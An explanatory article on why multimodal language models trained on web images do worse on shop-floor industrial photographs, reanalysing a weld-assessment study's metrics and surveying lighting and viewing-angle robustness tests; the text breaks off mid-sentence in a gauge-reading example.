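# Why multimodal language models trained on web images do worse on real industrial photographs

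## What differs between a web image and a photograph taken in a plant?

A multimodal language model takes images as well as text and answers in text. If a user shows it a photograph of a weld and asks whether the weld is good enough for a boat trailer, it gives a verdict with reasons. This appeals to manufacturers because a single model could in principle judge welds, read pressure gauges and spot a blocked walkway, without a separate vision system for each job.

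These models learned what things look like mostly from web images, which are pictures from public internet pages that somebody usually chose, framed and captioned for an audience. A worker or a mounted camera takes an industrial photograph in a workshop, plant or training centre to record a part, an instrument or a scene, and the photograph only has to be good enough for that. The two kinds of picture differ in how they look, what they show and how often the things they show are faulty.

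### One weld photograph, from phone to answer

If a 12-megapixel phone picture of a weld, 4,032 by 3,024 pixels, shows 200 mm of steel across its width, a pore half a millimetre wide is about 10 pixels across.

A picture is often shrunk before the model processes it. For GPT-4o, a model from 2024, OpenAI describes a rule that first fits the image into a 2,048-pixel square and then scales it down until the short side is 768 pixels. This reduces the weld picture to 1,024 by 768 pixels and leaves the pore two or three pixels wide. Newer models keep more detail. Anthropic's *Vision* guide gives size limits for Claude models from version 4.7 on, and applying them with the resizing rule in its *Coordinates and bounding boxes* leaves the same picture at 2,212 by 1,659 pixels, with a pore five or six pixels wide. GPT-6 Astra does not shrink a picture of this size by default. The loss of detail therefore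 depends on the model and its settings, which matters when reading older test results.

The software then cuts the image into a grid of square patches, 28 pixels a side for Claude and 32 for the newer OpenAI models. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that smaller patches preserve finer detail but give the model a longer sequence to process.

The vision encoder, the part that turns an image into numerical vectors the language part can process, then produces a vector for each patch. Its layers mix information between patches, so the vector for one spot on the weld also depends on the metal around it. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3, an open model from Google, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 patches, 4,096 in all, then reduces the grid by averaging to 16 by 16, which leaves 256 vectors. For the weld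 picture, that is one vector for every 12.5 mm of width. Each vector holds many numbers, so some trace of the pore may remain, but it is averaged over sixteen patches.

A small network then projects these vectors into the format that the language part uses for words. In Gemma 3 this is a single linear step. Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, uses a two-layer network that merges each two-by-two block of vectors into one "visual token", according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The model also feeds vectors from three depths of the encoder into the first layers of the language part, which gives low-level detail a second route to it. The language part processes the visual tokens together with the question and writes its answer one token at a time. It has no further access to the pixels unless the surrounding software lets it crop and zoom.

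*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) compared models that use the usual separately pretrained image encoder with models whose encoder is trained jointly with the language part, and with models that have no encoder. The jointly trained encoder did as well as the pretrained ones on questions about images, while the encoder-free models did worse. Every model learned from the same pool of captioned images, so the comparison doesn't show which design works best on photographs taken in a plant.

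### What the captions teach

The encoder learns from images that come with text. Most later work builds on CLIP, a method for which Radford, Kim and colleagues collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). They looked for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 search terms and took up to 20,000 pairs per term. The list of terms started with words that occur at least 100 times in English Wikipedia.

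Training works on a batch of N image-caption pairs at a time (32,768 for CLIP). One network turns each image into a vector, and another does the same for each caption. Training adjusts both networks so that the vectors of the N real pairs point in similar directions and those of the other N² − N possible combinations do not. Suppose a picture in the batch has the caption "porosity in a steel weld". Its vector has to match that caption better than thousands of captions about dogs, kitchens and football. Recognizing the weld will usually be enough, which is one reason to expect the model to miss details such as porosity.

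Later encoders follow the same idea on a larger scale. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) used a collection of 10 billion web images with 12 billion alt-texts, the short descriptions that page authors attach to pictures. The encoder learns to judge whether an image and a caption match, and during training a temporary text decoder also writes captions and locates the regions they describe. Qwen3-VL starts from this encoder. Its developers trained it further on more image-text pairs from the web, after another model had rewritten the captions to mention attributes and layout. Better captions help a model learn what the pictures show, but the pictures are still the ones people put online. Developers do add other material (for Qwen3-VL, 30 million in-house samples for reading text), but the makers of closed models publish much less about their training data, so nobody outside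 those companies can say how many plant photographs a commercial model has learned from.

### The same fault in a manual and on a phone

Porosity forms when molten metal traps gas as it solidifies, and it appears on the surface as small round holes. A welding manual illustrates it with a picture an editor picked because the holes are obvious. A clean bead fills the frame, photographed straight on in soft light, and the caption names the fault. In a welder's phone picture of the same fault, the bead may run off one corner. There is soot and spatter on the plate, the flash has overexposed a strip of metal, and the welder's hand shades the rest. The picture has no caption, and the pores are three dark specks among a dozen other dark specks.

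Khvatskii, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models Understand Welding?*, assembled two sets of weld photographs. For the web set, they searched Google Images for phrases such as "weld defects" and "good welds", prioritized manuals and guides, and kept only high-quality photographs. For the other set, they asked experienced welding instructors to photograph easy, moderate and difficult problems.

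A formula helps to sort the differences. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStressBench*, write an image as

I = F(M, V, L, G)

where M is material, V viewpoint, L lighting and G geometry, and F is the physical process that turns them into a picture. They built it for robot vision, but it carries over to inspection. The idea comes from computer graphics: the light that leaves a point on a surface towards the camera depends on how the material reflects, how much light arrives from each direction, and how the surface tilts.

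Wu and colleagues use V for viewpoint, which covers viewing angle, position and scale, including targets that run out of the frame or fill only a small part of it. L is lighting, which includes pictures that are too dark or too bright overall as well as local glare and shadow. M covers shiny, transparent and very dark surfaces, and parts that blend into their background. G covers clutter, stacking, bending, and objects that block each other. These factors interact on a weld, where the bead is rippled, shiny metal and tilting the phone a few degrees can move a highlight over the pore.

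The photographer largely controls V and L, but the site mostly determines M and G. For example, a photographer usually can't make a polished pipe less reflective or move the cables in front of it. The formula also leaves out the effects of focus, motion blur, sensor noise and compression, and Wu and colleagues accept that the equation they start from is not a complete camera model. We use the wider term "capture conditions" here to cover lighting, angle, position in the frame, scale, focus and camera settings.

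### Not all industrial photographs are bad photographs

The welder's phone picture is one type of industrial photograph and is not representative of the others.

A fixed inspection camera above a production line photographs every part under the same lighting, at the same distance and against the same background, so the result is often cleaner than a typical web image. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Multimodal Benchmark for Safety Assessment in Industrial Inspection Scenarios* that the well-known defect datasets mostly show parts at close range against controlled backgrounds. The inspection camera's pictures are still unusual in content, because they show bare metal parts, almost always without defects, and a fault may be a scratch that no one would photograph for a website.

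Their own dataset contains a third type of photograph, taken by 41 inspection robots on their regular rounds through tunnels, power facilities, sintering equipment, petrochemical plants and coal conveyors, by day and by night over several months. The lighting varies widely, and the pictures have reflections, obstructed views, sensor noise and cluttered backgrounds. The cameras also zoom, from a horizontal field of view of about 56 degrees down to 2.3, so a valve or gauge can appear at very different sizes in two images. Surveillance footage is similar in some ways, but the camera typically hangs high up and covers a wide area, so a person without a helmet may be a few dozen pixels tall.

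A model that does badly on one of these types may do well on another, so a claim about "industrial images" needs to specify the type.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

The general name for a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it has to work on is distribution shift. Write x for an image and y for the right answer. Training data follow one joint distribution, p_S(x, y), and the data in use follow another, p_T(x, y). Either can be split in two ways:

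p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

Which factor changes determines the kind of shift. The definitions below follow the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*.

In covariate shift, the appearance of the inputs changes, so p(x) differs, but p(y | x) stays the same. A model trained on the manual's pictures faces this shift when it is given the welder's photographs, which look different even though the correct label for porosity is the same. Bad lighting can make a photograph look unfamiliar, but it can also remove information, which is a separate problem. If the photograph is so dark that the pores are no longer visible, the answer can't be determined from the image, and training on dark photographs won't recover them.

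In label shift, the base rate p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use the example of medical diagnosis, where diseases cause symptoms and a disease can become more common without its symptoms changing. Weld faults cause visible marks in much the same way. A search for "bad welds" returns bad welds, while a decent production line produces mostly good ones. But the shop-floor set can also contain the larger share of bad welds. The expert whom Khvatskii and colleagues consulted judged 41 of 58 web welds (71%) acceptable for farm equipment, but only 26 of 95 shop-floor welds (27%), unsurprisingly, since the instructors had been told to photograph problems.

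Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), which means the same image can have a different correct label. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that this can happen when classes are relative to some frame of reference. For a weld, that frame is its use, so the same weld can pass for farm equipment and fail for aircraft. The expert accepted 43 of those 95 shop-floor welds for recreational vehicles and boats, 26 for farm equipment and 12 for aircraft.

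With a language model, part of this last problem is easy to fix, because the question can state what the weld will be used for. The use is then part of the input, so the rule for judging that input no longer varies. The problem remains when the inspector's standard for aircraft welds differs from what the model learned about them online.

Real comparisons rarely isolate one kind of difference. The two weld sets differ in both appearance and base rate, and *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) points out that the wording of the question can differ too. A lower score on shop-floor pictures therefore does not by itself show which difference caused it.

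### Counting right and wrong answers

The choice of score matters because some scores change with the base rate even when the model's behavior doesn't. Suppose a model detects 80% of porous welds (the positive class) and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. The table applies those rates to a test set in which one weld in five is porous and to a production run in which one in fifty is.

| | Test set, 100 welds | Production, 1,000 welds |
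|---|---|---|
| Porous, flagged (true positives) | 16 | 16 |
| Porous, missed (false negatives) | 4 | 4 |
| Sound, flagged (false positives) | 8 | 98 |
| Sound, passed (true negatives) | 72 | 882 |

Precision, the share of positive answers that are right, is 16 of 24 (0.67) in the test set but 16 of 114 (0.14) in production. Recall, the share of porous welds that the model finds, is 16 of 20 (0.80) in both. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it drops from 0.73 to 0.24 even though neither the photographs nor the model got worse.

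ROC-AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. With plain yes-or-no answers, ROC-AUC is 0.85 in both columns because it depends only on the two rates. *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation* reports the same pattern for six models, with ROC-AUC nearly flat except for small fluctuations when positives were extremely rare. It is therefore safer for comparing two sets with different base rates, but it is a poor guide to daily use. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots can mislead when negatives far outnumber positives. In the production column, six out of seven alarms are false despite the ROC-AUC of 0.85.

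Khvatskii and colleagues treated "acceptable" as the positive class, so low precision in their results means the model passed welds the expert would have rejected.

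## Do models do worse on shop-floor weld photographs than on weld images from the web?

Khvatskii and colleagues asked two multimodal language models the same questions about welds, and both scored lower on the instructors' photographs than on web images. This appears to be the only study that compares web images and shop-floor photographs of the same kind of object.

The shop-floor and web sets contain very different shares of good welds, and F1, the score used for the headline result, changes with that share. Correcting for this removes most of the gap for GPT-4o, the stronger model, but LLaVA-1.6, the weaker one, still does worse on the shop-floor photographs. Both results are imprecise because there are only 153 photographs in total.

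### Collecting and judging the welds

The instructors who took the shop-floor photographs had worked in manufacturing and now teach in apprenticeship and training programs. For each photograph, they wrote a short description of the weld and how to correct the problem. The University of Notre Dame's *Federally funded research explores how AI tools can improve manufacturing worker safety* lists the partners that helped gather images: a high school, a career center, a career academy, a community college and a local of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union. Khvatskii and colleagues say the pictures came from shop floors and training centers, but not how many came from each. Because most of the partners are schools, many of the "shop-floor" welds may be students' practice pieces.

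Some images in both sets had annotations, such as the word "CRACK" written on the metal or added digitally. A model could read the word instead of judging the weld, so the researchers checked every image and removed the annotated ones. They removed 15 of the 73 web images and 11 shop-floor photographs, which left 58 web images and 95 shop-floor photographs.

A welding expert then judged whether each remaining weld was acceptable for recreational vehicles and boats ("RV and marine"), for aircraft, and for farm equipment, answering yes or no for each use and writing down the reasons. The study treats these verdicts, 285 on the shop-floor set and 174 on the web set, as the correct answers when scoring the models. Since one expert judged both sets, differences in strictness between inspectors can't explain the gap.

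The two models were GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.6, an open model. Khvatskii and colleagues ran the 8-bit compressed version of LLaVA-1.6 that has about 7 billion parameters. It is far smaller than GPT-4o, and both models are now old.

For each weld and each use, the researchers first asked the model to describe the features that affect whether the weld is acceptable, then asked for a yes or no. Each use had a separate conversation, so an answer about aircraft could not influence the one about farm equipment. They ran everything three times with different random seeds and took the majority answer. For ROC-AUC, which needs a score, they averaged the three answers, which gave a coarse scale of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

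All of this was zero-shot, meaning the model saw no worked examples. The researchers also tried WeldPrompt, a prompting method with examples, but the comparison below uses only the zero-shot results.

### The published gap

The main summary score is micro-F1, which pools the verdicts for all three uses before calculating F1. GPT-4o scored 0.536 on the shop-floor set and 0.675 on the web set. LLaVA-1.6 scored 0.210 and 0.481.

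The gap varied by use. GPT-4o's F1 for farm equipment was 0.493 on shop-floor photographs and 0.696 on web images, a difference of 0.203. The difference was 0.134 for RV and marine and only 0.019 for aircraft. Poor lighting and awkward angles seem unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the same 95 photographs produced a large difference for farm equipment and almost none for aircraft. Farm equipment is also the use for which the two sets differ most in their share of acceptable welds.

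Khvatskii and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the models may have seen the web images, or similar ones, during training. They conclude that the models rely heavily on memorization when they classify welds. The second is that the pictures they used were taken under non-ideal conditions, with varied lighting and angles and with samples that differed in position, size and shape. They mention this when comparing their results with a specialized welding-assessment system that reached an F1 of 0.8 for defect detection, so it is more an explanation for low scores in general than for the gap between the two sets.

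Both explanations are plausible, but the study tested neither. It did not check whether any of the 58 web images was in either model's training data, or rephotograph the same welds under better conditions. Its results therefore can't be used to separate the two effects from each other or from the effects of other differences between the sets.

*Information Fusion* published a peer-reviewed version of the study by Khvatskii and colleagues in August 2025, with the same abstract as the preprint. In an article about the study, the University of Notre Dame wrote that the models did "significantly better" on curated online images. The study reports no significance test, so "significantly" can only have its everyday meaning here. Nitesh Chawla, one of the researchers, says in the same article that the discrepancy shows the need to train these models on real welding data. That may well be good advice,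 but the discrepancy supports it less strongly than it seems to.

### Recovering the counts

Khvatskii and colleagues publish scores without counts, but the sets are small enough to work out the counts from the scores. The counts below, and all the corrected scores based on them, are new calculations from the study's published tables.

The expert accepted 26 of the 95 shop-floor welds for farm equipment. GPT-4o's recall on these welds was 0.692, so it accepted 18 of the 26. Its precision was 0.383, so those 18 were 38.3% of the 47 welds it accepted. The expert had rejected the other 29. The same steps give the rest of the table.

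| Model and use | Shop floor: good welds accepted | Shop floor: bad welds accepted | Web: good welds accepted | Web: bad welds accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RV and marine | 22 of 43 (51%) | 10 of 52 (19%) | 22 of 35 (63%) | 4 of 23 (17%) |
| GPT-4o, aircraft | 5 of 12 (42%) | 3 of 83 (4%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 4 of 42 (10%) |
| GPT-4o, farm equipment | 18 of 26 (69%) | 29 of 69 (42%) | 24 of 41 (59%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
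| LLaVA-1.6, RV and marine | 5 of 43 (12%) | 6 of 52 (12%) | 14 of 35 (40%) | 4 of 23 (17%) |
| LLaVA-1.6, aircraft | 2 of 12 (17%) | 6 of 83 (7%) | 5 of 16 (31%) | 4 of 42 (10%) |
| LLaVA-1.6, farm equipment | 6 of 26 (23%) | 18 of 69 (26%) | 13 of 41 (32%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

"Good" means the expert accepted the weld for that use, and "bad" means the expert rejected it. As a check, summing the counts over the three uses reproduces the published pooled precision, recall and F1 for both models and both sets.

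GPT-4o's results for aircraft welds are similar on web and shop-floor images. For RV and marine, it rejects more good welds on the shop floor than on the web, and passes bad ones about as often. For farm equipment, it accepts more of both the good and the bad welds on the shop floor. It passes 29 of the 69 unacceptable ones there, which would be a serious problem for a farm equipment manufacturer whatever the web score is.

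### How much the choice of score matters

A model that accepted every weld without looking at the picture would get a micro-F1 of 0.692 on the web set, which is better than GPT-4o, and 0.443 on the shop-floor set. The gap of 0.249 is much larger than GPT-4o's 0.139, and it comes entirely from the difference in the share of good welds between the two sets, not from lighting, angles or memorized images.

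F1 also leaves out true negatives, as Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) point out in *Performance metrics in machine learning*. In the welding study, these are the bad welds that the model correctly rejects. GPT-4o rejected 80 of the 83 shop-floor welds that the expert considered unfit for aircraft, but F1 doesn't directly count those rejections.

Khvatskii and colleagues could just as reasonably have treated "unacceptable" as the positive class, since inspections are usually meant to find bad welds. The next table repeats the comparison with that choice and with two other common scores. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good welds that the model accepts and the share of bad welds that it rejects. Like ROC-AUC, it does not depend on the base rate, and guessing gives 0.5.

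| Score | GPT-4o, shop floor | GPT-4o, web | Accepting everything, shop floor | Accepting everything, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-F1, "acceptable" as positive class | 0.536 | 0.675 | 0.443 | 0.692 |
| Micro-F1, "unacceptable" as positive class | 0.806 | 0.733 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy, all uses pooled | 0.726 | 0.707 | 0.284 | 0.529 |
| Balanced accuracy, average of the three uses | 0.662 | 0.691 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

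With "unacceptable" as the positive class, GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.6 both score higher on the shop-floor photographs than on the web images. LLaVA-1.6, for example, has an F1 of 0.780 on the shop floor and 0.679 on the web. This reversed gap is as unreliable as the original and does not show that shop-floor photographs are easier, because a larger share of positives raises F1, and unacceptable welds make up 72% of the shop-floor verdicts but only 47% of the web verdicts.

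Accuracy also doesn't show whether models do worse on shop-floor photographs. GPT-4o agreed with the expert on 72.6% of the shop-floor verdicts, only one percentage point more than the 71.6% it would have scored by rejecting every weld.

Balanced accuracy is the fairest of the four for this comparison, and on that score the gap is 0.029.

### Putting both sets on the same mix

There is also a way to keep F1 and make it comparable. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, worked on fraud detection, where the share of fraudulent transactions can change a lot from one day to the next, and precision with it. Their solution is to calculate what precision would have been at a fixed reference share:

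corrected precision = TP / (TP + w × FP)

w = [π / (1 − π)] × [(1 − π₀) / π₀]

TP and FP are the true and false positives, π is the share of positive cases in the actual test set, and π₀ is the reference share. Recall does not change. On credit card data, the formula gave values very similar to those obtained by repeatedly drawing random subsets with the desired mix and averaging the results.

For GPT-4o on farm equipment, the shop-floor set has 26 good welds and 69 bad ones, and the web set has 41 good and 17 bad. Weighting each bad shop-floor weld by w = (26/69) × (17/41), or about 0.156, gives the shop-floor set the same ratio of good to bad welds as the web set. The 29 bad welds that GPT-4o accepted then count as about 4.5, which raises precision from 0.38 to 0.80 and F1 from 0.493 to 0.742.

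The next table does this for both models and all three uses. The middle column gives the F1 each model would get if it made errors at its shop-floor rates on a set with the same numbers of good and bad welds as the web set.

| Model and use | Shop floor, as published | Shop-floor error rates, web mix | Web, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RV and marine | 0.587 | 0.625 | 0.721 |
| GPT-4o, aircraft | 0.500 | 0.551 | 0.519 |
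| GPT-4o, farm equipment | 0.493 | 0.742 | 0.696 |
| GPT-4o, pooled | 0.536 | 0.670 | 0.675 |
| LLaVA-1.6, RV and marine | 0.185 | 0.195 | 0.528 |
| LLaVA-1.6, aircraft | 0.200 | 0.246 | 0.400 |
| LLaVA-1.6, farm equipment | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.473 |
| LLaVA-1.6, pooled | 0.210 | 0.274 | 0.481 |

After correction, GPT-4o's pooled gap between web and shop-floor scores shrinks from 0.139 to 0.005. The corrected shop-floor score is higher than the web score for aircraft and farm equipment, but a gap of about 0.10 remains for RV and marine.

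The size of the correction depends somewhat on which mix of cases is used as the reference. Applying GPT-4o's web error rates to the shop-floor mix gives a pooled F1 of 0.588, compared with its actual shop-floor F1 of 0.536, which leaves a gap of 0.052. The mix of cases therefore explains between 63% and 96% of GPT-4o's published gap. This range reflects only the choice of reference mix, not sampling error.

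For farm equipment, the corrected F1 score is higher on the shop floor than on the web, but GPT-4o was slightly worse at telling good welds from bad ones on the shop floor. Its balanced accuracy was 0.64 there and 0.68 on the web. When most welds are good, a model that labels welds good more readily can get a higher F1, and GPT-4o did so on the shop-floor photographs. Matching the mix of good and bad welds makes the F1 scores comparable, but it doesn't remove this effect.

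### How big the remaining gaps are

GPT-4o has a higher ROC-AUC, a measure that does not depend on the base rate, on the web images than on the shop-floor photographs in all three categories, by 0.035 to 0.052. The published values are 0.745 on the web and 0.710 on the shop floor for RV and marine, 0.779 and 0.727 for aircraft, and 0.693 and 0.644 for farm equipment.

With so few welds, gaps of this size could easily be chance. The Hanley–McNeil approximation gives a standard error of about 0.08 for the RV and marine gap in ROC-AUC, and so a rough 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.20. That range is consistent with GPT-4o being somewhat better on shop-floor photographs, equally good, or a lot worse. The standard errors for the other two uses are larger, at about 0.11 and 0.10, because one of the classes in each set is so small.

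The three gaps are in the same direction, but they are weaker evidence than three independent tests would give. All three use the same photographs, and a weld that is good enough for an aircraft will usually be good enough for farm equipment too. If a few of the web images happened to be easy, all three scores on the web images would go up.

For GPT-4o, the study doesn't show a gap beyond the one caused by the mix of cases, but it was too small to rule one out. Detecting a true ROC-AUC difference of 0.05 four times out of five would take about 3,300 photographs, more than twenty times as many as the study had.

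LLaVA-1.6 is a different case. Its pooled gap only falls from 0.271 to 0.207 on the web mix, and the correction in the other direction removes even less. Balanced accuracy tells a similar story:

- For RV and marine it was 0.50 on the shop floor and 0.61 on the web.
- For aircraft it was 0.55 and 0.61.
- For farm equipment it was 0.48 and 0.63.

On the shop-floor photographs, LLaVA-1.6 accepted 12% of the good RV and marine welds and 12% of the bad ones, so it did no better than guessing. On the web images it did slightly better than guessing, but still worse than GPT-4o did on either set.

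This gap is also uncertain. For RV and marine welds, the difference in balanced accuracy is 0.11 with a standard error of about 0.07, which is only suggestive, and the difference in ROC-AUC is just 0.038. The best evidence comes from farm equipment, where ROC-AUC was 0.462 on shop-floor photographs and 0.681 on web images, a gap a little over twice its standard error. But part of the web result for farm equipment depends on 17 bad welds, of which LLaVA-1.6 accepted one. If it had accepted three, its balanced accuracy on the web images would have been 0.57 instead of 0.63.

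Small models may handle only clear, textbook-like pictures, while larger ones may be less sensitive to the kind of photograph. Two models are far too few to establish this, especially since they differ in much more than size.

### What else differs between the two sets

Correcting for the base rate changes how much the good and bad welds count, but not how hard each weld is to judge. Baygin and colleagues make a related point about their own table of metrics. When they call a score independent of the base rate, they mean only that it doesn't change if the class mix changes while the error rates stay fixed. They don't extend the claim to other kinds of distribution shift.

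In the welding study, the web images and the instructors' photographs very likely differ in difficulty. People who put weld faults online tend to pick obvious ones, while the instructors also photographed difficult problems. Suppose a model correctly rejects 95% of obviously bad welds but only 60% of borderline bad ones. It would wrongly accept 5% of the bad welds in a set where all of them are obvious, and 22.5% in a set where half are borderline. This gap would appear even if both sets had the same share of bad welds and every picture were perfectly lit.

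The comparison does not control for picture quality. Khvatskii and colleagues filtered the web set for quality but describe no such filter for the shop-floor set. If the remaining gap for LLaVA-1.6 is real, it could come from blur and glare, harder welds, unfamiliar-looking workshops, or all of these. The study has no measurements of lighting, angle or scale for individual pictures, so readers cannot separate these causes.

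The labels also come from a single expert, and experts can judge the same weld differently. *The Subjective Judgement of Weld Quality and its Effect on Production Cost* (2013) describes a test in which experienced auditors visually inspected welded parts for certain defects. They disagreed with each other and gave inconsistent assessments when they inspected the same part several times. In a second test, with staff from different departments of the company, ratings of the samples ranged from "good" to "need to be repaired". An assessment of remote visual inspection by the US nuclear regulator (NRC) is consistent with other studies in which using several inspectors made the results more reliable. Khvatskii and colleagues acknowledge the subjectivity and describe their scores as a measure of agreement with an expert, but with a single labeler, there is no way to know how often a second expert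 would have agreed.

Errors in the labels make a model look worse than it is. If good and bad welds are equally common and 10% of the labels are wrong at random, a model with a true ROC-AUC of 0.75 will appear to have 0.70. That loss of 0.05 is about as large as GPT-4o's biggest gap. So if the expert's labels were right for the web images but wrong for one in ten of the shop-floor photographs, the label errors alone could produce the whole difference.

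The expert judged the welds from photographs, so a poor photograph could mislead the expert as well as the model. The NRC assessment found that lighting is important for detecting flaws, and it warns that cracks are hard to see near weld ripples or close to the edge of a weld, where there may be shadows. A photograph that hides a crack from GPT-4o may also hide it from the expert. Both would then accept the weld, and the study would count GPT-4o's answer as correct. Poor photographs can therefore make the models look better or worse than they are, depending on whether the model and the expert make the same mistake.

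Most of these differences probably favor the web images, which have better picture quality and more clear-cut cases. GPT-4o's small corrected gap is therefore a little more impressive. Some of LLaVA-1.6's remaining gap, however, may be due to harder welds and not to the way people photographed them.

### Newer models and other photographs

No published study appears to have repeated the comparison with newer models. The closest follow-ups test models on weld photographs without a matching web set, so they can't show whether the models would have done better on web images.

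*Visual large language models for welding assessment* (Olkov and Gavrilov, 2025) cites the welding study and uses a public dataset with varied lighting, camera directions and clutter. The models had to name the defects in each picture from a list of eight categories, one of which was "good welding". The largest version of Google's open Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, found 144 of the 214 labels in the test images but also gave 160 wrong ones. It missed all 18 cases of overlap and excess reinforcement, two faults in the shape of the weld bead. Here too the smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, did much worse, finding only 75 labels and giving 257 wrong ones. The test does not show whether a model's size affects the gap between web and shop-floor pictures.

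GPT-4o can also do well on photographs of real industrial parts. In *Automating Industrial Quality Assurance*, Liu, Koch and colleagues (2026) tested it on 584 photographs of real starter motors, 386 of them defective. It reached a ROC-AUC of 0.90 without training on the task, far higher than its score on either set of welds. The tests are not directly comparable, because the part is different and the researchers had improved their prompts along the way. They too caution that people assigned the labels by subjective judgment. Still, this result would be hard to explain if GPT-4o failed on anything that did not come from the web.

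In the most recent test, *Closed-loop weld lobe development in resistance spot welding using large language models*, Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave photographs of 471 spot welds to three much newer models: Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-5.6 and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. In spot welding, two electrodes press overlapping metal sheets together and an electric current melts the metal between them. Each model had to use photographs of the front and back of a weld to classify it as acceptable, undersized, or showing expulsion, which means that the current had driven molten metal out of the joint. The dataset also includes measurements, such as the diameter of each weld and the force needed to pull it apart, which are a much firmer basis for assessing a weld than one person's opinion of a picture.

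Without examples, Claude judged 84.1% of the welds correctly, Gemma 70.5% and GPT-5.6 49.7%. But 435 of the 471 welds were acceptable, so a program that always answered "acceptable" would have scored higher, at 92.4%. Claude accepted all 13 undersized welds. GPT-5.6 caught six of them, but it also rejected more than half of the acceptable welds.

Working back from the published percentages, as with the welding study, shows that GPT-5.6 recognized 22 of the 23 expulsion welds, Gemma 19 and Claude 18. Averaged over the three classes, the hit rate is 0.63 for GPT-5.6, 0.55 for Claude and 0.52 for Gemma, compared with 0.33 for guessing. GPT-5.6 therefore ranks first on this measure despite having the lowest accuracy, but there are only 13 undersized welds, so a few different answers could change the order again.

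## How much do lighting, viewing angle, position and scale each matter?

Controlled tests can measure how much poor light or an awkward angle hurts a model's performance, which the welding study could not. Researchers change one thing about a picture and ask the model the same question again. Most of these tests use household scenes, everyday photographs or computer renderings, so the effects may be larger or smaller in photographs taken in a plant.

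Scale looks like the biggest risk for inspection, because a small fault can vanish when the software shrinks the picture. Darkness alone reduces accuracy surprisingly little, but the grain that comes with it reduces it more. Viewing angle matters most when the model has to measure something, such as the position of a gauge needle. The evidence on position in the frame is the weakest, because it comes from very old models.

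Some changes destroy information, such as lighting too dim to show the pores. Others, such as turning the picture upside down, only rearrange the pixels, so if the correct answer stays the same, any loss of accuracy comes from the model.

### Lighting

In a dark photograph, the signal is weak and noise from the camera sensor makes up more of what remains. In *DarkQA*, Park, Ha and colleagues (2025) separated these two problems. They took pictures of 52 indoor scenes and reduced the exposure by 2, 4, 6, 7.5 or 9 stops, where each stop halves the light. They made two versions of every picture, one that was only darker and one that also had realistic sensor noise.

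In the version without noise, a reduction of s stops changes a stored pixel value x to

x′ = x × 2^(−s/2.2)

The 2.2 accounts for the curve that image files use to store brightness. Darkening an image by nine stops lowers pure white from 255 to 15, which leaves 16 of the 256 brightness levels. A scratch with a value of 120 on metal with a value of 126 disappears because both values become 7. A black cable on a white wall would still be visible.

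All the models that Park and colleagues tested got worse as the pictures degraded. Software that brightens dark images helped at some levels, but it did not fully restore the accuracy seen in good light.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) measures the effects of individual distortions. It applies 49 kinds, most at three strengths, to the pictures in two sets of multiple-choice questions. The averages below cover nine open models on 869 questions from MMBench, a general test of visual understanding. The version published at the ICML conference extends the test to 15 models, including GPT-5.4-mini, and reports the same overall pattern.

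Multiplying every pixel value by 0.1, which is about as dark as a reduction of seven stops, lowered scores by only 1.6 percentage points on average. Another table in the preprint lists a loss of 4.0 points for the Qwen3-VL models alone, which is still modest but hard to reconcile with that average. Strong shot noise, the grain that appears when a sensor catches too little light, lowered scores by about 5 points for Qwen3-VL and by more than 12 for InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3. This suggests that grain does more harm than darkness, although the strengths of the two can't be measured on a common scale. MMBench questions are mostly about things that are easy to see, and darkness would do more to hide a faint scratch.

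The direction of the light matters too, because it determines where highlights and shadows fall. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, used a generative model to relight 300 everyday photographs with three artificial light sources. They placed the lights either at random or with an algorithm that searched for the arrangement most likely to make an image encoder misclassify the picture, trying 20 arrangements in each of up to 200 rounds.

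LLaVA-1.6 answered 64% of questions correctly on the original pictures, 50% under random lighting and 43% under lighting searched for to make the model fail. Across the six models, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points under random lighting and by 20 to 26 under the searched-for lighting. The results under random lighting are the better guide to a plant, where nobody arranges the lamps to fool a model. Even those drops may be too large, because GPT-4o rated the randomly relit pictures as clearly less natural than the originals, and some of the errors may come from flaws in the relighting.

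### Viewing angle

When a flat surface is photographed at an angle, its width in one direction is multiplied by the cosine of the angle from head-on. It spans 23% fewer pixels in that direction at 40 degrees, and about two thirds fewer at 70 degrees. Moderate angles therefore mostly change where features of a flat part appear in the image, while steep angles remove detail. On a part with depth, such as a pipe joint, some surfaces are hidden completely.

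A pressure gauge shows how rearranged information can still lead to a wrong answer. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10 bar over 270 degrees, or 27 degrees per bar, with zero at the lower left. The needle points 45 degrees to the right of vertical, so the correct reading is 6.67 bar. The photographer stands well back but 40 degrees to one side, which squeezes the dial horizontally. The needle now appears at

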